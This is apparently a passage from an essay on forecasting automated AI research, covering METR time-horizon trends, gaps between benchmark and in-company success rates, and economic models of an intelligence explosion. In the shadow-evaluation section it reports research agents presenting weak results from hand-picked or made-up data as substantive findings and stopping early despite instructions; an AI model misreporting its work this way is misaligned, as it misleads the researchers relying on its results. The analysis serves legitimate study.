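As the previous section mentioned, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. They analyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a method that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. When they tested the method on groups of tasks left out of the fit, it predicted success better than a straight-line version like METR's on all 12 of their measures.

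An AI with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only a little better at tasks of every length than one with a 4-minute horizon, although they are almost two doublings apart on METR's chart.

If AI ability rises by the same amount every month and difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, the horizon doubles at regular intervals and the chart shows a straight line. On a flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises as tasks get longer, the same monthly gain takes the horizon through several doublings at once, so the line should jump. Leading models crossed this stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 1 hour.

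METR's published line shows no such jump, because a straight-line formula cannot produce one. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, the published horizons match their own estimates of AI ability almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The chart therefore seems to record ability on METR's tasks well but convert it to hours only approximately. The conversion was least accurate for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their corrected horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes today's starting level.

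### Growth that speeds up

If difficulty rises more and more slowly for very long tasks, steady gains in ability would make the horizon grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. *AI 2027* predicts something like this. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require an AI to learn to plan and to notice its own mistakes. An AI that can already keep a project going for a year may need few new skills to keep it going for two. *AI 2027* also argues that an AI as good as people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

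One version of their model made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and the sum of all of them, however many there are, is

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

Suppose the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, starts at 1 hour and first doubles in 4 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings then take 10.8 months, compared with 12 if every doubling took 4 months. That difference is too small to show up in METR's data. But the horizon reaches 512 hours after about 24 months instead of 36, and it becomes infinite after 40 months.

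A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised this model in 2025. He objected that the shape of the curve largely determined the answer, whatever METR measured. The example above shows why. Starting from a horizon of 1 minute instead of 1 hour would delay the 512-hour mark by 24 months under exponential growth, but by only 7 months under this curve. Titotal also objected that the case for the curve rested on general arguments rather than the data. Replying for the authors, Eli Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended superexponential growth as likely.

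The argument from infinite horizons is reasonable, but it implies only that growth in the horizon must speed up at some point if AI is to match people at everything, not that it has started to or that 10% is the right figure. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* tries to estimate a date from the data by comparing how quickly success falls with task length for AI and for people. Once the two rates are equal, the calculation divides by zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The figure in the title, more than 800,000 years, shows how unstable the result becomes as the rates get close. It calls the trend in those rates "quite noisy".

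Early results fell below the curve in *AI 2027*. The curve showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that August, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached only about 1 hour 10 minutes.

Doubling times have become shorter. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's figure from November 2026 is about 110. Superexponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would exponential growth whose doubling time dropped once or twice. Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely changed the range of dates he had assumed at the start.

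### Hours or index points

The same progress can look exponential or linear depending on the unit. METR's formula for success has the same form as the one behind the ECI. In METR's formula, the model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon, and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes humans. A steady gain in ability therefore appears as a straight line in index points and as an exponential in hours. This is why Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons when it tests whether progress has accelerated.

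From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, for example, the time horizon rose from 5.3 hours to 12. Measured in hours, that increase was larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it was 1.2 doublings on top of about 13 since GPT-2. Neither measure is the correct one, since nobody has a natural unit for AI ability. If the time people need for tasks grows exponentially with difficulty, modest, constant gains in AI ability are enough to make the horizon grow exponentially.

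The length of the horizons also depends on the tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The models ranked in much the same order and had similar horizons under a different formula, in which success decays exponentially with human time. But according to the paper, these horizons summarize one benchmark and would change with the type of task and the people used for comparison.

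Changing the unit does not by itself change the forecast date. Extending a straight line in ability gives the same date as extending an exponential in hours, provided both forecasts convert the target in the same way. The unit matters when it influences which curve seems natural. A forecaster who thinks in hours might consider a constant gain of 20 hours a year cautious, but on the ability scale it would be a sharp and continuing slowdown. Similarly, a straight line in the ECI is not evidence against exponential growth in hours.

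### Where to start the line

Every fit also depends on its first data point. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, on three measures: the ECI, a combined index of mathematics tests, and METR's horizons. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The tests may explain part of the change. METR's suite combines 66 very short software tasks with longer ones from other collections. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up once models could do the short tasks and their scores depended on the long ones. The ECI could have a similar problem, because many of the newer benchmarks test reasoning, which the newer models are best at. The agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

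METR's January estimates of the doubling time ranged from 89 to 196 days depending on the start date, and that choice greatly changes the forecast even one year out. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 19 hours a year later, while 131 days gives about 37. In January 2026 Cotra extended the long trend to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth was real. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours, the length of task that recent models could finish by November.

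The later start date gave the better forecast that time, but a forecaster who restarts the line after each apparent break will always extrapolate from the latest burst. The same choice has come up again at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

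### Which ceilings the record rules out

METR's November update found that some AI capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This gives a rough lower limit for any ceiling. The growth rate of a logistic curve falls in proportion to 1 − L/K, where L is the current level and K is the ceiling, so at a third of the ceiling the doubling time is already 50% longer than at the start. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about 20% either side of the estimate, so a slowdown of that size would probably be visible by now, but the latest doubling time is shorter than the earlier one. If a time horizon of 40 hours is therefore less than a third of the ceiling, the ceiling is above 120 hours.

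That rules out the levelling-off at 4 to 14 hours that the fits by Ge and colleagues implied, but not a ceiling of 150 hours, just short of a work-month. For targets not far beyond the data, the choice among curves that keep growing makes only a moderate difference. Moss's three versions reach a one-month horizon within ten months of one another, but their dates for a 125-year horizon are two and a half years apart. METR's chart fits both growth that stops before a work-year and growth that speeds up until the horizon is infinite, so a forecaster who expects either has to give a cause for it.

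## Does success on test tasks carry over to real AI research?

Extending METR's latest figures gives a time horizon of one work-month in July 2027. That date applies to automated research only if an AI that can do month-long tasks of the kind METR sets can also do month-long research, which is the third premise of the argument. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well AI does their own staff's work, so outsiders can now check part of this premise.

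### How test tasks differ from research

Suppose somebody wants to turn the chemistry experiment from the first section, in which a researcher tries a new mix of training data, into a test task. They would have to supply both mixes, fix the size of the models, choose the chemistry benchmark and set a pass mark. The agent would then not have to work out whether the idea is worth the computing power, whether the benchmark really measures chemistry skill, or whether a colleague has already tried the same thing. It would also get a result within hours, whereas a company may not know whether the change was worth making until the next big training run, months later.

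METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most valuable work, which tends to involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's first suite, and their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Automatic tests of a bug fix, for example, check whether the program gives the right output for certain inputs. If the fix passes, the program's maintainers may still reject it because it is hard to read, lacks documentation or breaks something the tests don't cover. A horizon calculated from automatic tests therefore overstates the length of tasks on which agents can produce code that maintainers will accept.

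AI companies also train their models on checkable tasks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to train models this way to choose a research direction, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Test tasks therefore come disproportionately from the part of research that models are best trained for.

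### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents finish, without human intervention, the tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks the figures down by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
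| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The other 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher helped, so the 75% failure rate that Udinmwen (2026) reported in TechRadar is too high. Such help is common. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful 4–8-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

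The low figure for inference code is some evidence against the view that agents lack only judgement, because it is fairly easy to check whether such code gives the right answers fast enough. Agents probably struggle more because the code has to fit into a large system that few people outside the company have seen.

For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each task and estimate how long a person would have taken. Nobody timed people on these tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures come from an updated method, so the two reports are not directly comparable. If the new method also leaves out uncertain outcomes, the success rates could be too high. For example, if 20 of every 100 tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 37 of the other 80, the reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate would be 37% if all the uncertain tasks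 were failures.

Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI cautioned. Once they learn what agents are good at, they will delegate more of it, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference tasks, increasing monitoring's share of the tasks from one quarter to three quarters would raise the overall rate from 39% to 66%. There is some evidence of such a shift. Monitoring runs, the task with the 79% success rate, was among the uses of agents that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August.

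The bias could also go the other way. A researcher who trusts the agents more may give them vaguer or harder tasks that would take a person the same number of hours, and the figures would then understate the improvement. The 46% also applies only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They rarely delegate some kinds of work, such as high-level planning, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 46% of all 2–4-hour tasks in AI research.

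### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

The writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He calculated 80% horizons from OpenAI's report and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, then compared them with the horizons that benchmarks imply, which he estimated from the models' ECI scores. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The horizons on the curve in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long.

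Those comparisons match each company's horizon with an estimate for the same model. Naam also compared the companies' horizons with his 26.7-hour estimate for the best models of September 2026. That estimate was 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

We can roughly check the 12-minute figure with METR's formula. If we treat every task in a band as having the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for one band and 5.7 for the other), each month's two success rates determine the horizon h and the steepness β. β was about 1 in March and about 0.66 in October.

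| Horizon on delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Most of these horizons are shorter than any task in the two bands, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The October figure of 16 minutes is still close to Naam's 12 minutes.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The table shows the same stagnation at 80% success, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. It therefore doubled about every five months, within the range of three to seven months that METR has measured on its own tasks. The best 50% horizon on METR's tasks was 12 hours in early 2026, 14 times the March figure in the table, and about 40 hours by November, 18 times the October figure. Given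 the errors in all four numbers, the gap at 50% hardly changed. Agents became much better at finishing long tasks but kept failing at a minority of short ones.

One of three replies Naam lists to his argument is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure for this purpose. The ratio can be estimated without the ECI, because METR has since tested recent models on longer tasks. On METR's tasks, 80% horizons have been 4 to 10 times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. That is 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is consistent with Naam's ratio of 33 but well below his ratio of 133, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours.

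Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate a speed-up of about twelvefold from its internal models. But a lead would not by itself explain the gap between benchmark results and results at work. Naam compared the two for the same model, and a better model should do better on both. Anthropic's experience would count against him only if its models' success on benchmarks carried over to real work much more than its competitors' does. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic can't show whether this is so, because it is a rise in benchmark scores on well-defined tasks.

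The reply about impossible tasks is stronger. Every task in METR's suite should be possible, because METR designs the tasks and has had people complete many of them. In real work, researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow or a fix for a bug that doesn't exist. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of tasks. The next table shows the October horizons recalculated for different shares of impossible tasks.

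| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | METR's 40 hours ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 18 |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes | 11 |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1 hour 18 minutes | 7 |

The share of impossible tasks is unknown, though it can't be above 21% for monitoring training runs, where agents succeeded 79% of the time. Even a fairly small share greatly changes the 80% horizon, so Naam's choice of 80% is a fragile basis for comparison. The 50% horizon changes less and remains several times shorter than METR's even if 30% of tasks are impossible.

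Part of the remaining gap may arise because the two scales count different people's hours. METR times newcomers, while the estimates at OpenAI may be for a researcher who already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an insider 2 to 8 hours, a range that includes all the 50% horizons in the table. If this explanation is right, METR's measurements are sound, and forecasters are mistaken when they read "a month of work" as a month of an experienced researcher's work.

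Closing a gap of 7 to 18 times at 50% success would take 2.8 to 4.2 more doublings, or 10 to 15 months at METR's latest rate and 14 to 21 months at the five-month doubling time inside OpenAI. That moves the forecast date for a work-month from July 2027 to between spring 2028 and spring 2029. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt 2027 dates based on time horizons, but a much weaker reason to doubt 2029 or 2030. The evidence is stronger if automated research needs 80% reliability, since there seems to have been little recent progress at that level, judging by OpenAI's figures.

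### Work that a program cannot score

Delegated tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, but a researcher has still decided what to ask for. Kinniment and colleagues tried to come closer to testing that kind of decision by adding tasks that depend on judgement to METR's November suite. In one, models had to design a new evaluation, meaning a test of what AI systems can do. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

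Models are nevertheless getting better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably METR would not use every design that meets its minimum standard. These ratings have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

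*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional computing power for experiments, and full access to the web, but it could not look up the answer because the findings were not yet online. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the result as they would any conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

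Both authors gave clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, understood the questions, and proposed directions that closely matched those of the human authors. They went wrong when they pursued these directions, testing their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. They then presented their negative results as substantive findings, though such data could not support them.

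Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. In dozens of rounds of revision, an agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats but kept going in the same direction. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to spend it.

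Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because anonymous conference review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a company can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in. The experiment also had no human comparison. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, and a person with six days might have failed too. But lack of time doesn't explain the results, because the agents didn't use all their time.

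The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, to find out whether the original software had caused the failures, and saw nearly all the same ones. Both models are older than the ones researchers were using by November, so a study from August can't show that the weaknesses are still there.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. In one of his examples, experts and AI models both score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts', and would match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. He also cites a benchmark of research taste, in which a model designs experiments to improve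 another model with as little computing power as possible. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026.

Todd gives good evidence that AI is improving even where a program can't check the answer, but weaker evidence about how soon AI will have the judgement that research needs. Scoring an argument is easier than coming up with one, and the benchmark of research taste supplies the goal, so a model never has to choose a problem. Todd acknowledges that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than other abilities, and estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. A lag of that length is compatible with research being automated around 2029, but hard to reconcile with it happening in 2027.

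### AI research as a search for measurable gains

Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies may not need much of the judgement that these studies test. He starts from mathematics, where in about three years AI went from adding unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

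He then argues that the missing abilities matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly care about a hard problem for the understanding that solving it may bring. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and doesn't need a theory of why. Working through long lists of ideas could therefore be enormously valuable in AI, even though it would be a poor way to advance mathematics. Patel thinks current models are suited to this work because they are extremely persistent and good at combining ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Its main component, attention, was already well known, and an AI researcher he knows thinks people could have developed the transformer two years earlier.

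The evidence supports Patel when success can be measured by a number. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat expert humans at improving AI systems, for instance by speeding up the training of a small language model. They also mention OpenAI's announcement in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Companies pay for this kind of AI research. Patel could fairly say that the shadow evaluations tested something else, since a company that wants a more efficient model doesn't need a paper good enough for NeurIPS.

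The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff interviewed by OpenAI said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

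Still, results in AI research are harder to check than proofs in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, and a valid proof stays valid, whereas a training experiment takes far more computing power and gives a noisy result. If agents test a thousand useless changes and noise makes 5% of them look helpful, they will report about 50 false discoveries. Repeating those 50 experiments would rule out all but two or three. A more serious problem is that a change that helps a small model may do nothing for one a hundred times larger, and no company can afford a thousand training runs at full size. Somebody has to choose the few changes worth trying at that size, which takes the kind of judgement that Patel's argument was meant not to rely on.

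The transformer example has a similar weakness. The combination looks easy to find now because we already know which one worked. A tireless agent in 2015 would have had thousands of other plausible combinations to test, with much less computing power than is available today.

Agents' persistence also seems to depend on having a score to improve. The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped their boldest ideas within hours and left much of their budget unused. A measurable goal may not always be enough either, judging by OpenAI's 25% for inference code.

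Patel's argument is strongest for a company in which people set the goals and AI does most of the searching. The Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast for 2027 would also have to set its own goals, which includes designing the evaluations used to judge whether a search has found something better. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But a company might need only a few people for that work, in which case AI's weak judgement could delay full automation by years without slowing progress much.

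## If AI improves AI, does progress speed up or die down?

Once AI systems do AI research, better AI adds research labour, which speeds up progress. But research also uses up the easier improvements, which slows progress down. How long any speed-up lasts depends on which effect is stronger.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two researchers then need three months to write six papers, and the four researchers after them need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.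 If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third just over a month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

### The loop as an equation

Economists who study innovation write the same idea as

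growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ measures crowding, which occurs when researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.7. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once.

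While people do the research, L grows as companies hire. Progress is steady when the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which happens when A grows r times as fast as L. Steady exponential progress in software therefore depends on exponential growth in the number of researchers.

When AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. The table shows how long it takes to reach a given improvement when β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

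| Total improvement | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | 13 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 16 times | 34 months | 24 months | 20 months |
| 64 times | 64 months | 36 months | 26 months |
| 1,024 times | 182 months | 60 months | 35 months |
| Infinite | never | never | 46 months |

With λ at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. With λ at 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The sum in the first case has the same form as the one for time horizons in *AI 2027*, but here the change from one doubling to the next follows from λ and β, which researchers can try to measure. An observer would learn very little from the first year about which case holds, since a fourfold improvement takes 11 months in the first and 13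 in the second.

Whether progress speeds up depends only on r, but how fast it speeds up depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.2 means researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. With no crowding (λ = 1) and a β of 0.83, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the doublings take 55 months in total.

All of this assumes that computing power stays fixed. If companies keep adding computers to run AI researchers, L grows with both software and hardware, and when r is below 1, progress settles at a steady rate instead of dying down. Software efficiency then doubles r / (1 − r) times for every doubling of computing power, or about 2.3 times if r is 0.7. The equation also leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could hold back even a very large workforce.

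### Estimates of r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. It compares research effort with results in fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine, and finds that keeping progress at its historical rate took more and more research. The chip industry needed about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the density of chips every two years or so.

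This shows only that β is above zero, which doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips was about 5. Forethought cites estimates of about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware in general. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's figures measure research by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. When only the number of researchers grows, the relevant r is the one for labour alone, which would be lower.

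Most estimates for software are lower too. Researchers usually get them by comparing a field's efficiency growth with the growth in the number of people publishing papers in it. The table combines estimates from Forethought's report with others in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
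| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Forethought |

Language models are the most relevant field, and theirs is the only range in the table that lies entirely above 1.

Forethought's best guess of r for AI software in 2025 was between 1 and 4. Eth and Davidson adjusted the measured values upwards because estimates based on training efficiency miss new capabilities and improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Including either could raise r by up to a factor of two. They then cut the range to 0.5–2, because past software progress took place while computing power was growing fast, which let researchers pick the easiest ideas at each new scale.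 They couldn't do that with a fixed stock of computers. Both adjustments are judgements, and the second leaves open whether an explosion would happen, because the range now includes values below 1.

Chan and colleagues calculated how progress would speed up given the measured values, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The equation gives infinitely fast progress two months later, so it must stop being accurate before then. The calculation also uses central estimates. At the lower end of the range for computer vision, progress would slow down from the start.

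Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Counting the authors in one field misses ideas that come from other fields. If the missing fields grew more slowly than the counted ones, total research input grew more slowly than estimated, and the true r is higher. The estimates also measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Nobody knows whether research reduces the two at the same rate.

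Growing computing power may have distorted the estimates even more. Some improvements, including the transformer, help large models far more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without certain innovations and could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If companies needed ever more computing power to get those gains, researchers working with a fixed amount could expect much smaller gains.

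The equation itself may also fail when growth is very fast. Economists have tested it on economies and industries that grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve growth of several hundred percent a year. More data on the past would make estimates of r more accurate, but wouldn't show whether a single r still describes research at that speed.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

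The basic equation treats a better AI as equivalent to having more AIs. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, enough first-year students could do better AI research than the field's best researcher. His model separates improvements in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, from improvements in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

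In this model, a software-driven explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks with very few resources, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate r for each, and both must be above 1 for an explosion.

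For efficiency, he divides the growth in what a unit of computing power can do by the growth in research staff at leading companies. Efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year and staff about 1.24 times, which gives an r of 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which had been doubling every 131 days, and attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. He also assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those in METR's suite, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

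The last input is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is higher, the tasks people still do hold up research less, because extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for them. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, and the resulting r for capability is 3.45.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs over the published ranges, and both values of r were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He is surer that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its r was lower in 80% of the draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

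That rate is very uncertain. Tadepalli combines four estimates of it. One, based on falling prices for running open models, would give an r of 1.36 by itself. It measures the right kind of efficiency, but only for a small set of models over a year and a half. Another counts only the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, and would give an r of about 0.1. The answer therefore depends mainly on whether AI researchers could keep finding scale-dependent improvements without larger computers.

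The r for capability may be less certain than it looks. Tadepalli relies on METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. A fixed gap between METR's tasks and real work wouldn't affect his result, because his calculation uses only the growth rate. But the 80% horizons estimated in the previous section from OpenAI's figures rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October 2026. At that rate, the r for capability would be about 0.6, and human work would limit progress. Those horizons are too rough to establish this, but if research needs reliable AI, they make it risky to treat capability as settled.

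Tadepalli's model would also count an AI that is far better than any person at choosing research directions only as more efficient at that task. The AI Futures Project's forecasts rely heavily on such superhuman research taste, so a low r in Tadepalli's model is weak evidence against them.

### A singularity, or only a much faster pace

The calculations so far include only research on software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add other research sectors and the economy that pays for them. Advances in one sector help the others, and higher output finances more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

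Progress can then speed up even if no single sector passes the threshold alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by computing power. Progress speeds up if the two values of r add up to more than 1, so 0.7 for software and 0.4 for hardware would be enough. But new chips would take years to design and manufacture, while software improvements can be used almost immediately.

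In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity, meaning a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, but Chan and colleagues found no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. The simulation also assumes that software research is automated, so it can't support a forecast of when that will happen.

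Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a singularity is harder to reach than such models suggest. The equation treats feedback as continuous, as though every small improvement immediately helped to find the next. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help to find the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

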